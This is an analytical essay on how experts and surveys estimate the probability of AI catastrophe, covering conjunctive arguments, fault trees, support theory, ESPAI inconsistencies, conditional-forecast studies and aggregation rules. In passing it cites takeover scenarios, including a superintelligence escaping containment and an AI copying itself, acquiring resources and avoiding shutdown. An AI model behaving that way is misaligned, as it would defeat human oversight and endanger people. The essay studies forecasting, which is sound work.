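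When asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance that all six premises were true at 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Soares's objection predicts a gap in this direction, but the gap doesn't prove that any of them was incoherent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median overall answer even when everyone is consistent. For example, if three people judge two premises, one might give 10% and 90%, another 90% and 10%, and the third 10% to both. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But if each person multiplies their own answers, two get 9% and the third gets 1%, so the median overall answer is 9%.

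Nine earlier reviewers of the argument gave probabilities for all six premises, and eight of those reviewers gave an overall estimate that roughly matched the product. They probably just multiplied, in which case their overall estimates are not an independent check. The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who shared Soares's worry about long chains of premises. His probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He may have included catastrophes that don't fit the premises.

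Even a real gap between the direct estimate and the product wouldn't show which to trust. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people for the probability that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half consistently rated the combination as no more likely than its least likely event, and the group greatly overestimated its probability. This is close to the conjunction fallacy and suggests that the superforecasters' 1% could be too high rather than their 0.2% too low. But multiplying is easier when events are independent. With connected premises like Carlsmith's, the product's accuracy depends on the conditional estimates that go into it.

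### Missing branches and split ones

Fault trees have a different weakness, because people rarely notice what is missing from them. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012, reprinted from 1978) gave people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, and asked them to imagine 100 cars that wouldn't start and divide them among the branches. The diagram had seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". Other people did the same with a tree that had three of the branches removed.

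The cases from the missing branches should all have moved to "all other problems". If the removed branches had accounted for 40 cars in 100, for example, that category should have grown by 40. But even experienced mechanics increased it by only about half as much as they should have, and people without their training did worse. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one.

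Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people don't fully adjust for causes missing from a fault tree: they forget those causes, are unsure which category they belong in, or trust the tree to be complete. They identified forgetting as the most general problem, because causes that the tree doesn't list are harder to bring to mind. Uncertainty about the categories also contributed. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches. Experts on AI risk would probably do no better than the mechanics since, unlike the mechanics, they have no experience of the failure they are judging.

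The car experiment fixed the total at 100 failures, so it shows only how people divide blame among causes. Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, extends the idea to the probability of the event itself. In their account, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that a description A brings to mind, and s(B) is the same for the alternative, then

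judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Listing the ways A could happen brings more evidence to mind, which raises s(A) and therefore the judged probability. Tversky and Koehler asked some people how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Others judged the same event in three separate parts, heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and their answers added up to 73%.

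An expert who sees catastrophe split into misuse, loss of control, war and other routes should therefore give it a higher probability than one who sees only the word "catastrophe". Listing the ways humanity might come through safely should lower the estimate. Carlsmith's argument does something like this, because each premise draws attention to another way the catastrophe might not happen. Support theory and Soares's objection both imply that an outcome will seem more likely when people see many separate ways to reach it, and less likely when they see many conditions it must meet. This has not yet been confirmed for AI catastrophe.

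### Trees and stories for AI

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree for one kind of AI disaster, in which an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and takes control. Near the top are six conditions:

- it is possible for an AI to reach superintelligence in this way
- people build the AI that starts the process
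- they fail to contain it
- they fail to make its goals safe
- it doesn't make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from causing harm

Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to these conditions because they thought doing so rigorously would need much more research. But all six must hold, so anyone who gave each one 50% would end up with 1.6%, the same as in a six-step forward chain. Working backward therefore doesn't avoid Soares's problem. The result depends on whether the tree has AND gates or OR gates, and this one has AND gates at the top.

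It also covers only AI that improves itself, which Carlsmith emphasized less than many earlier writers did. Each model leaves out routes to catastrophe that the other includes, so neither could give the total risk from AI. Adding their results would count some catastrophes twice.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, doubt that event trees and fault trees are enough by themselves, because an AI catastrophe would involve technical, economic and political factors that affect one another. A blog post that works back from an imagined failure, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), gives an example. Restricting access to the most advanced models might prevent some disasters, but it could also make a dangerous concentration of power more likely. If a fault tree has separate branches for misuse and concentration of power, an analyst who lowers the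 probability of misuse because of new restrictions has to remember to raise the probability of concentration of power.

Breaking a catastrophe into steps, forwards or backwards, doesn't help if nobody has imagined that catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and damage of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat. There is a precedent in terrorism insurance, where the American government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner and the wind speed.

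Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This is sensible because people who explain an outcome tend to find it more likely afterwards, and the writers don't estimate the probability of the disasters they invent. But the underwriters still read a vivid, detailed story, and added detail raised the estimates of professional forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. Carpenter and colleagues expect detailed stories to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency. In their mathematical model, the process works better than relying only on past events, but the model can't show how real underwriters would react to the stories.

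Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on the best way to model AI risk. Older engineering methods assume that analysts can list in advance how a system might fail, which is reasonable for a reactor but much less so for an AI system that people can use for almost anything. One alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others. It lets an analyst include a common cause, such as society's competence, instead of relying on experts to allow for it. But the network needs many more conditional probabilities than a simple chain, and experts find these hard to estimate.

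Another framework that Jackson and colleagues describe works in both directions. Analysts trace forward from what an AI system can do to the harm that might result, then backward from areas where harm could occur to the features of the system that would make it possible. Working backward, they may find a route that no forward scenario included. Working forward, they may find that a frightening outcome needs an ability the system lacks. The framework gives its results as broad bands of risk, with the assumptions behind them. A band seems more honest than a single percentage, given that ten-point changes to Carlsmith's premises produced an eightfold range of results.

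## Conditional and unconditional questions about catastrophe

A survey can ask how likely an AI catastrophe is if some development occurs, such as the arrival of HLMI, or how likely it is overall. The law of total probability limits how the two answers can differ. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers put the risk at 9% on average when they assumed that HLMI would arrive and at 16.2% without that assumption. These averages are hard to reconcile with that law, though the answer format probably explains some of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute has used conditional questions to find out why worried experts and sceptical forecasters disagree. Assuming a particular development mostly shifted their disagreement elsewhere instead of resolving it.

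These results concern catastrophe rather than milestones. But none of the studies randomly assigned people to answer the same question with or without an assumption, so the effect of the assumption alone remains uncertain.

### What the overall risk has to equal

The law of total probability is the rule behind the earlier example about safeguards, in which the overall risk was a weighted average of two conditional ones. Let C now be a catastrophe caused by AI, and let H be the arrival of HLMI at some point. Then

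P(C) = P(C given H) × P(H) + P(C given not H) × P(not H).

The formula holds only if C means the same thing throughout. If a researcher counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe in one answer but counts only extinction in another, her answers can violate the formula without contradicting each other.

Most people who worry about AI seem to think that a future without HLMI would be safer. If so, their estimate of the overall risk should be lower than their estimate of the risk given HLMI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) distinguish the overall chance of extinction this century from the chance after the arrival of "transformative AI", which could do all economically valuable work better than people. They describe such AI as the main contributor to the overall figure. Anyone who agrees should put the risk given very advanced AI at least as high as the overall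 risk.

### Four ESPAI questions about catastrophe

In 2023, AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in four ways.

| What researchers judged | Number who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run impact, such as human extinction, assuming that HLMI exists at some point | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Catastrophe from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Catastrophe from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
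| Catastrophe from "future AI advances" within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Researchers answered the first question by dividing 100% among five kinds of impact, from extremely good to extremely bad. For each of the last three, they gave a single probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the three extinction questions as mostly consistent with one another and close to the answers about HLMI. This is a fair description of the medians, but the highest mean is more than twice the lowest. A reader's impression of what AI researchers believe therefore depends on which question and which average a journalist reports.

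Conditional questions of this kind are older than ESPAI. In 2012 and 2013, four groups of experts answered a short questionnaire about HLMI and the superintelligent machines that might follow it. They put the chance that this development would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. That figure includes outcomes that are merely bad, so the contrast with 5% doesn't mean that experts have since become much less worried.

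### A narrower cause with a higher risk

If humanity dies out because it can't control advanced AI, it has died out because of AI advances. The reverse isn't true, since a government could use perfectly obedient AI to destroy or subjugate everyone else. A consistent person's answer to the question about control therefore can't be higher than their answer to the general one. Yet the median answer was 10% among researchers asked about control and 5% among those asked the general question.

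Different people answered the two questions, but chance poorly explains the 3.2-percentage-point difference between the means, which is about 2.7 times its standard error. The medians were the same in 2022 as in 2023, and the 2022 means were 20.5% for the question about control and 15.7% for the question about AI advances in general.

Naming a cause may have made catastrophe easier to picture, as support theory predicts. Another possibility is that some researchers read the phrase "human inability to control" as though the inability were already a fact. They would then have estimated the risk of catastrophe *given* that humans can't control AI, which should be higher than the overall risk. In that case the 10% would be an answer to a conditional question that AI Impacts didn't mean to ask, rather than an error of probability. The team could test this by asking how likely it is that humans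 will be unable to control advanced AI *and* that this will cause a catastrophe.

### An assumption that seems to lower the risk

The gap between 9% and 16.2% is the stranger result. If HLMI has a 90% chance of ever arriving and x is the risk without it, the law of total probability requires

16.2% = 9% × 0.90 + x × 0.10,

which gives x = 81%. AI would have to be nine times as likely to cause a catastrophe if it never reached HLMI as if it did. If HLMI's chance is above about 92%, no answer works, because x would have to exceed 100%. Even if its chance is only 50%, x is about 23%, more than double the risk with HLMI.

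ESPAI's timing questions don't show how likely researchers think HLMI is to *ever* arrive, but 90% is a reasonable guess. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, asked about a somewhat easier milestone, AI that outperforms people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median estimate of the chance of reaching it by 2100 was 88% among concerned participants and 90% among sceptics.

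Averaging can't explain this result, although it can sometimes make consistent individual answers look inconsistent as a group. Suppose every researcher thinks catastrophe is at least as likely with HLMI as without it. Each researcher's overall estimate of the risk is then no higher than their estimate given HLMI, so the average overall estimate can't be higher than the average estimate given HLMI.

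Averaging makes the 81% figure less certain, because the researchers who worry most about HLMI may also be the most confident that it will arrive. However strong that link is, futures with HLMI can contribute at most 9 points to the average overall risk. At least 7.2 points must therefore come from futures in which HLMI never arrives and AI causes a catastrophe anyway. If the average chance that HLMI never arrives is 10%, AI must cause a catastrophe in at least 72% of futures without HLMI.

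Different samples can't explain the gap either. AI Impacts gave every respondent the HLMI question and, at the end of the survey, one of the three extinction questions at random. About 97% answered the HLMI question and 95% answered an extinction question, so the two averages come from largely the same people. The gap is also more than eleven times the standard error of the 16.2% figure. The order of the questions may have mattered, though, because by the end respondents had spent about a quarter of an hour thinking about the future of AI, and some of them had thought about its dangers.

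The assumption can lower the risk in one logically sound way. If HLMI exists at some point, nothing destroyed civilisation before it arrived. Someone might think that terrorists will use a much weaker AI to design a deadly virus in the 2030s. That catastrophe counts towards the overall risk, but if it prevents HLMI from ever existing, it doesn't count towards the risk given HLMI. Some researchers may have reasoned like this, but it would explain the whole gap only if almost half of the overall risk came from disasters that strike before HLMI, which seems too much.

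Researchers may also have understood the outcomes differently. Someone who expects benevolent machines to take over might count that as permanent disempowerment without thinking it extremely bad. But "extremely bad" could also include disasters short of extinction or disempowerment, which would raise the HLMI figure.

The form of the answer probably matters more. Partition dependence pulls people towards an even split, which is 20% for each of the five impacts but 50% for a yes-or-no event. If researchers believe on average that the risk is 5.5%, and their answers move about a quarter of the way to an even split, their average answers to the two questions would be almost exactly 9% and 16.2%. Both the 5.5% and the size of the pull were chosen to fit those results, so this shows only that a modest pull would be enough to explain the difference. The medians suggest that many people weren't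 affected at all. Much of the difference comes from high answers. Only a tenth of researchers gave 25% or more to an extremely bad impact, while a quarter gave at least 19% to catastrophe from AI advances.

The 2022 results make this explanation less convincing. AI Impacts used the same two forms of answer that year, but the mean was 14% when the question assumed HLMI and 15.7% when it didn't. With a 90% chance of HLMI, those means imply a risk of about 31% without HLMI, which is odd but much less so than 81%. The gap widened in 2023 mainly because the mean for the question that assumed HLMI fell to 9%, and the form of the answer can't explain that change because it was the same in both years. Only 149 people answered the general question in 2022, so the true gap that year could have been several points wider than measured, though probably not as wide as in 2023.

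In a cleaner test, the survey team would ask everyone for a single probability of the same catastrophe and tell a random half to assume that HLMI arrives. The team should also ask how likely HLMI is to arrive and how likely catastrophe is if it doesn't. They could then check the formula for each person.

### Asking two opposing groups for conditional forecasts

In the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both estimates are unconditional, so they don't show whether the groups disagreed about how AI would develop or about what it would do to people.

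In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for an eight-week debate. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. At the start, the median estimate of the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the sceptics. The definition covered extinction, or a collapse of population or output lasting at least a million years. Unlike ESPAI's definition, it excluded a future in which billions of people survive but hold no power.

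Participants then looked for "cruxes", events whose occurrence would change their minds, most of them due to be settled by 2030. For each event E, they gave its probability and the risk of catastrophe if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the risk if it didn't happen by rearranging the law of total probability:

P(C given not E) = (P(C) − P(E) × P(C given E)) / (1 − P(E)).

One concerned participant, referred to as Yael, put the overall risk of catastrophe at 22.9%. She gave a 31.5% chance that safety evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and a 30.5% risk of catastrophe if they did. Her estimate of the risk if they didn't must therefore be 19.4%.

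This calculation also exposes some contradictions, because inconsistent answers can produce a negative probability. The researchers asked people to revise such answers, and dropped them if they still made no sense. They discarded only 13 of 647 sets of answers, including seven that implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100%. The test is lenient, though. Someone who puts the overall risk at 25% will pass whatever risk they give conditional on an event with a 20% chance. ESPAI's averages would also pass if HLMI has a 90% chance, because they would imply a risk of 81% without HLMI, which is implausible but possible.

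### Different pictures of the same assumption

A conditional question asks people to assume that the condition will come true. Some people instead give the chance that both the condition and the catastrophe will happen. In 2003 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Simon Handley and David Over reported experiments in which participants read descriptions of packs of cards and judged "if" statements about them. About half of the participants judged the conditional probability, while most of the rest judged the chance that both parts of the statement were true.

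Reading "given" as "and" changes an answer little when the condition is nearly certain, but much more when it is unlikely. If ESPAI researchers made this mistake, and HLMI has a 90% chance, their 9% stands for a conditional risk of 10%, which does little to solve the puzzle. If an event has a 2% chance and would bring a 5% risk of catastrophe, a person who makes the same mistake will answer 0.1%, a fiftieth of the correct figure.

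Even people who understand the question may imagine the assumed future differently. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to assume that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said this would make an AI catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Within the concerned group, six expected less risk and five expected more.

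Two members of that group show how this can happen. "Vincent" put the risk at 60% with such growth and 13.9% without it, because growth on that scale would mean very powerful AI existed. "Stella" put it at 1% with the growth and 19.8% without. She noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so she concluded that the growth would mean people had learned to control powerful AI. A third participant pointed out that humanity would have to survive the year of growth, much as it would have to survive until HLMI in the ESPAI question.

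A bad event can lower the estimated risk for similar reasons. The researchers asked on two occasions about a future in which AI kills people in two separate events, with more deaths in the second. With about ten minutes per forecast, the concerned group's median risk in that future was 37%, well above its usual level. With about an hour, it was 17%, below its usual level. The group may have used the extra time to think more about how governments would respond to the deaths, though there is no way to confirm this from the data.

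Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people's prior views shape how they imagine the condition in a conditional question. When told to assume that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine a minor incident that only technically meets the condition. Their conditional estimates will then differ partly because they are thinking of different events.

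### Learning of a pause and causing one

The concerned group put the risk at 9% if countries enforced an international pause in AI development of at least six months by 2030, and at about 22% if they didn't. These figures are what people would believe on learning whether a pause had happened, so they don't show that the pause itself would more than halve the risk. A world where countries agree on a pause probably differs from ours in other ways. Its governments can cooperate and take the danger seriously, and they might have avoided catastrophe without the pause.

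An invented example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. Without a pause, the risk of catastrophe is 10% in a careful world and 30% in a careless one, and a pause lowers the risk by one percentage point in either world. The chance of a pause is 19% in a careful world and 1% in a careless one.

If a pause happens, the world is 95% likely to be careful, so the risk is 0.95 × 9% + 0.05 × 29%, or 10%. If no pause happens, the world is only 45% likely to be careful, and the risk is 0.45 × 10% + 0.55 × 30%, or 21%. The conditional estimates are 11 points apart, even though the pause itself lowers the risk by only one point, whether or not the world is careful.

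Statisticians write the risk after someone *causes* a pause as P(C given do(pause)), to distinguish it from P(C given pause). In the example, the risk is 19% if someone forces a pause on a world that could be of either kind, and 20% if someone prevents one. A government deciding whether to impose a pause needs the 19% figure, while a forecaster judging how worried to be after hearing of one needs P(C given pause), which is 10%.

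An event that lowers risk can also be a sign that risk is high. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of new AI regulations that reduce risk but pass only because AI has become alarming. A forecaster could become more worried on hearing of the regulations and still think them a good idea. The researchers acknowledge that participants could read the conditional questions as asking either what the event would cause or what they would believe after learning of it. From participants' written reasoning, they judged that most took the second reading, so the forecasts provide little evidence about which policies would work.

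### Conditional trees

In a related project, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find better conditions to ask about. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. They defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, with AI as a direct cause. An expert might name one event, then a second that would matter if the first happened, so the questions branch. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions.

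Eight forecasters, nearly all official superforecasters, then judged how likely each event was and how their estimates of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. McCaslin and colleagues used these answers to calculate each question's "value of information", the amount a person expects to learn from the answer. A question scores poorly if the event would be shocking but is almost certain not to happen, or if it is likely but would barely change anyone's mind.

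For events due by 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). The most informative question was about AI causing large numbers of deaths and society failing to respond effectively. On average, it provided only about 6% of the information that forecasters would gain from learning for certain whether AI causes extinction.

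The score measures what people *expect* to change their minds, which may differ from what actually does. If a forecaster exaggerates how strongly he would react to an event, the question about it looks more useful. The study's tree of expert estimates also looks more precise than it is. Because the experts had answered different questions, the researchers calculated the conditional risks by multiplying the group's average overall risk of 17% by the average relative change for each event. No expert gave the resulting figures.

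Researchers can partly test conditional forecasts about catastrophe, which is an advantage over unconditional ones. Once an event has happened, they can ask the forecasters again and see whether their estimates have changed as predicted. In 2023, the concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave 20%. The concerned group said its median estimate of the risk would be 20% if that happened and about 24% otherwise, so a later survey of the same people could compare their new estimates with those figures. This would show whether people can predict their own opinions, but not whether those opinions are right.

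Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened some of the questions to the public. The forecasting platform pairs the extinction question with each of four early indicators, and people can forecast extinction with and without the indicator. Asking for both forecasts is better than calculating one of them, because forecasters can see what their answers imply.

### Where the disagreement went

If the concerned group and the sceptics had disagreed mainly about whether some development would happen, their estimates should have converged once both groups assumed it did. The table shows their median estimates under several assumptions.

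| Assumption | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1.0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 40% | 0.20% |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI development of at least six months | 9% | 0.09% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI pursue the right goals | 2% | 0.10% |

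Whether an assumption narrowed the disagreement depends partly on how one measures it. With no assumption, the concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics'. When the groups assumed that evaluators had found the dangerous abilities, the ratio fell to 25, but the gap barely changed, from about 25 percentage points to 24. The gap was smallest when they assumed very good news, such as an agreed theoretical solution. But each group gave such a solution only a 5% chance, and without one their estimates would be about as far apart as with no assumption.

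The law of total probability also limits the effect any crux can have. A person's estimates with and without the event, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, must average to her present estimate, so she can't expect to become less worried on average. Two people can expect their estimates to move closer only if they calculate that expectation using a compromise between their probabilities for the event.

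The question about dangerous abilities illustrates this. Yael thought the event 31.5% likely, while a sceptic called "Blake" thought it 15% likely. Rosenberg and colleagues used a compromise of about 22%. At that probability, the evaluators will probably find nothing, and Yael will become less worried. Blake's estimate of catastrophe would stay near 0.2% either way. Their gap of 22.7 points is therefore expected to shrink by about one point, or 5%. This was among the best cruxes for bringing the two sides together, mainly because the concerned group would be reassured if nothing happened.

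Assuming that powerful AI arrives does little to narrow the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group, since both already thought it about 90% likely by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics gave a median answer of 2450 and the concerned group 2045.

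The groups' estimates were closer when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm, including a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being. The concerned group gave such outcomes a 40% chance over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave them 30%. But the concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics put most of it later. Much of the dispute had shifted from whether AI would do terrible harm to when it would and how bad the harm would be.

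Part of the disagreement was about whom to believe. Of the events that could happen by 2030, the most informative for each group was a change of mind by people who currently agreed with that group. If three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs.

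Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar divide among 111 AI experts. Some tended to see AI as a tool that people can control, and others as an agent that people may not be able to control. Those who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that people could simply turn it off if it misbehaved. If beliefs cluster like this, most of the disagreement will remain when a conditional question asks experts to assume one of them, because the two sides will still disagree about the others.

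## Combining estimates that were asked in different directions

A survey team that asks a question in two directions gets two sets of answers but usually publishes one headline number. In the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts gave the two sets equal weight, which produced a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Using only one set would have given a date of about 2040 or 2057, depending on the set. Surveying more people wouldn't show which date to trust. The choice of weights also affects estimates of catastrophe by a given date, but the effect has to be calculated because no survey has asked for the date of a catastrophe in both directions.

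### From three points to one curve

Grace and colleagues combined the HLMI answers in two steps. They began by fitting a gamma curve to each person's three pairs of year and probability. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time. For each person, the team chose the two numbers that made

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

as small as possible, where the person gave probability p₁ for year t₁ and so on, and F(t) is the curve's probability for year t. This works for both directions, because either version of the question leaves three such pairs.

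The team then averaged the curves year by year. If three people's curves give 10%, 20% and 60% for 2040, the combined forecast for 2040 is 30%. Let A(t) be the average curve for researchers who gave years, B(t) the average curve for researchers who gave probabilities, and w the weight on the latter. The combined forecast is

F(t) = (1 − w) × A(t) + w × B(t).

| Weight on researchers who gave probabilities | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
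|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Half | 2047 |
| All | About 2057 |

The equal-weight date is slightly earlier than the midpoint of the other two because the team averaged probabilities, not dates. Equal weights are reasonable when nobody knows which direction is more accurate, but they aren't evidence that the answer lies in the middle. Some experiments slightly favour supplying a value and asking for its probability, and a reader persuaded by them would choose a larger w and get a later date. Someone more impressed by how early AI reached several milestones might choose a smaller w and get an earlier date.

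### Why more respondents don't close the gap

Large groups can be more accurate than their members because individual errors partly cancel. Grace and colleagues mention this in defence of surveying thousands of researchers, but they also count the effects of wording as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. Errors cancel only if some estimates are too high and others too low, and the direction of a question shifts many people's estimates the same way.

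Suppose researchers would give an average probability of θ for HLMI within 20 years if the direction of the question had no influence. Asking for years shifts their average answer by a, and asking for probabilities shifts it by b. If the groups have n₁ and n₂ members and individual answers have a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error of the combined estimate, as a measure of θ, is

[(1 − w)a + wb]² + σ²[(1 − w)²/n₁ + w²/n₂].

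The second term is sampling error, which shrinks towards zero as the groups grow. The first term doesn't contain n₁ or n₂, so it stays the same however many people answer.

The spread of the 2023 answers suggests a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. With about 850 people in each group and equal weights, the standard error of the combined estimate is 0.7 points. Quadrupling the size of both groups would halve that error. But the median probability of HLMI within 20 years was 50% in one group and 30% in the other, and a larger survey would only measure that 20-point gap more precisely.

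The survey also can't show how to divide the gap between a and b, because the data would look the same in each of three cases. If asking for years raises the estimate by 10 points and asking for probabilities lowers it by 10, equal weights give the right answer. If only asking for years distorts the estimate, raising it by 20 points, the equal-weight estimate is 10 points too high. If only asking for probabilities distorts it, lowering it by 20 points, the equal-weight estimate is 10 points too low.

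Readers can mistake a narrow sampling interval for agreement. The interval around the combined HLMI forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which Grace and colleagues explain is because the sample was larger, not because the predictions were more similar. Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. He recommends shading the middle half of the curves instead, to show how much researchers differ. To show the effect of direction, the graph also needs a separate curve for each version of the question.

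### Other ways to fit and combine the curves

In a 2024 reanalysis, Adamczewski tested whether the 2023 results depended on the choice of curve. A gamma curve can pass through any two of a respondent's points, but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits seemed extremely poor. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

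The rule for combining the curves matters more. Grace and colleagues used the mean, but Adamczewski prefers the median, which takes the middle person's probability for each year. In the examples he plotted, the median curve starts lower than the mean and later overtakes it, which suggests less uncertainty about when the event will happen. He says his confidence that the median is an improvement is "very low".

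His caution makes sense, because the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL) for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. If 55 people in a hundred give 2% and the other 45 give 98%, the mean is about 45%, which nobody believes, and the median is 2%. If six people then move from the lower cluster to the higher one, the mean rises by about 6 points but the median jumps to 98%.

Some forecasters recommend a third rule, the geometric mean of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p). The rule multiplies the odds from n people, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. Very low estimates lower this result much more than they lower the ordinary mean. Adamczewski compares a pair of estimates of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary mean is about 5% for both pairs, while the geometric mean of odds is 3.2% for the first and 1.0% for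 the second.

This rule fails when people answer 0% or 100%, as many ESPAI respondents did. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, so a single one makes the combined estimate 0%, whatever the other answers are. A single answer of 100% makes it 100%, and if the group contains both, the result is undefined.

An analyst can replace the extreme answers with milder ones, but then the replacement largely determines the result. Suppose nine people put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and one puts it at 0%. With the same ten answers, the geometric mean of odds is 8.0% if the analyst changes the zero to 1%, 5.2% if she changes it to 0.01%, and 3.4% if she changes it to one in a million. This is a bigger problem for catastrophe than for most milestones, because sceptics may well answer zero.

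The median can handle answers of 0%, 100% and "never", which is a practical argument for it even if its apparent confidence is misleading.

### Whether to combine different wordings at all

Adamczewski also combined the answers about HLMI with those about FAOL, giving each question equal weight. The table compares his result with that of the earlier method.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
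|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

*These are Adamczewski's figures. His 50% date for FAOL is slightly earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.*

The combined forecast reaches 80% before either of the separate ones. Mixing the two groups couldn't do that if the combined forecast still used the mean, so switching to the median must be the main cause. The combined forecast also makes the profession look more certain than it is. It gives 80% by 2103, but the middle half of individual estimates for that year runs from 25% to 100%.

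He argues for combining the two questions partly because of how people use the results. He treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question, and when a survey reports them separately, readers can choose the date they prefer. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only the HLMI forecast, and one also gave the much later FAOL forecast.

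The opposing view is that researchers have no single opinion to recover if their answers change this much with the wording. In that case, the θ in the error formula doesn't exist, and the combined date reflects the survey's design as much as anyone's beliefs. If AI Impacts added a third wording that produced answers around 2200, the combined date would be later even if no researcher changed their mind.

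Adamczewski replies that anyone who objects to combining results should do so consistently. Grace and colleagues kept the HLMI and FAOL results separate but combined answers from the two question directions. Adamczewski agrees that the separate results should be available, but thinks a useful summary needs to combine them.

He is right about the inconsistency, but combining the two directions is easier to defend than combining HLMI with FAOL. Both directions concern the same event, while "task" and "occupation" may have brought different events to mind, so an average of HLMI and FAOL may not be a forecast of any single event. The equal-weight forecast across directions is a usable compromise as long as the two separate forecasts appear next to it.

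### Carrying the timing gap into estimates of risk

A forecast of HLMI can be turned into a dated estimate of catastrophe. Let r be the chance that HLMI leads to catastrophe. If catastrophe can happen only through HLMI and would follow it at once, then

P(catastrophe by year t) = r × P(HLMI by year t).

The following risks use an r of 5%, which was the median answer to the 2023 question that assumed HLMI. For researchers who gave years, the HLMI probabilities at 10 and 40 years are rough estimates from linear interpolation between median answers.

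| Period | Risk, using HLMI dates from researchers who gave years | Risk, using HLMI probabilities from researchers who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 20 years | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 40 years | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| No deadline, if HLMI is certain to arrive eventually | 5% | 5% |

The direction of the timing question more than doubles the estimated risk over 10 years but makes no difference to the estimated risk without a deadline. It therefore matters to a government deciding what to do in the next decade, but not to someone who cares only whether a catastrophe ever happens.

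These figures are illustrations, not forecasts by the researchers. They leave out every other route to catastrophe, including weaker AI. They also combine medians from different questions, as though one typical person had given both answers, and assume that the 5% does not depend on how respondents were asked for it.

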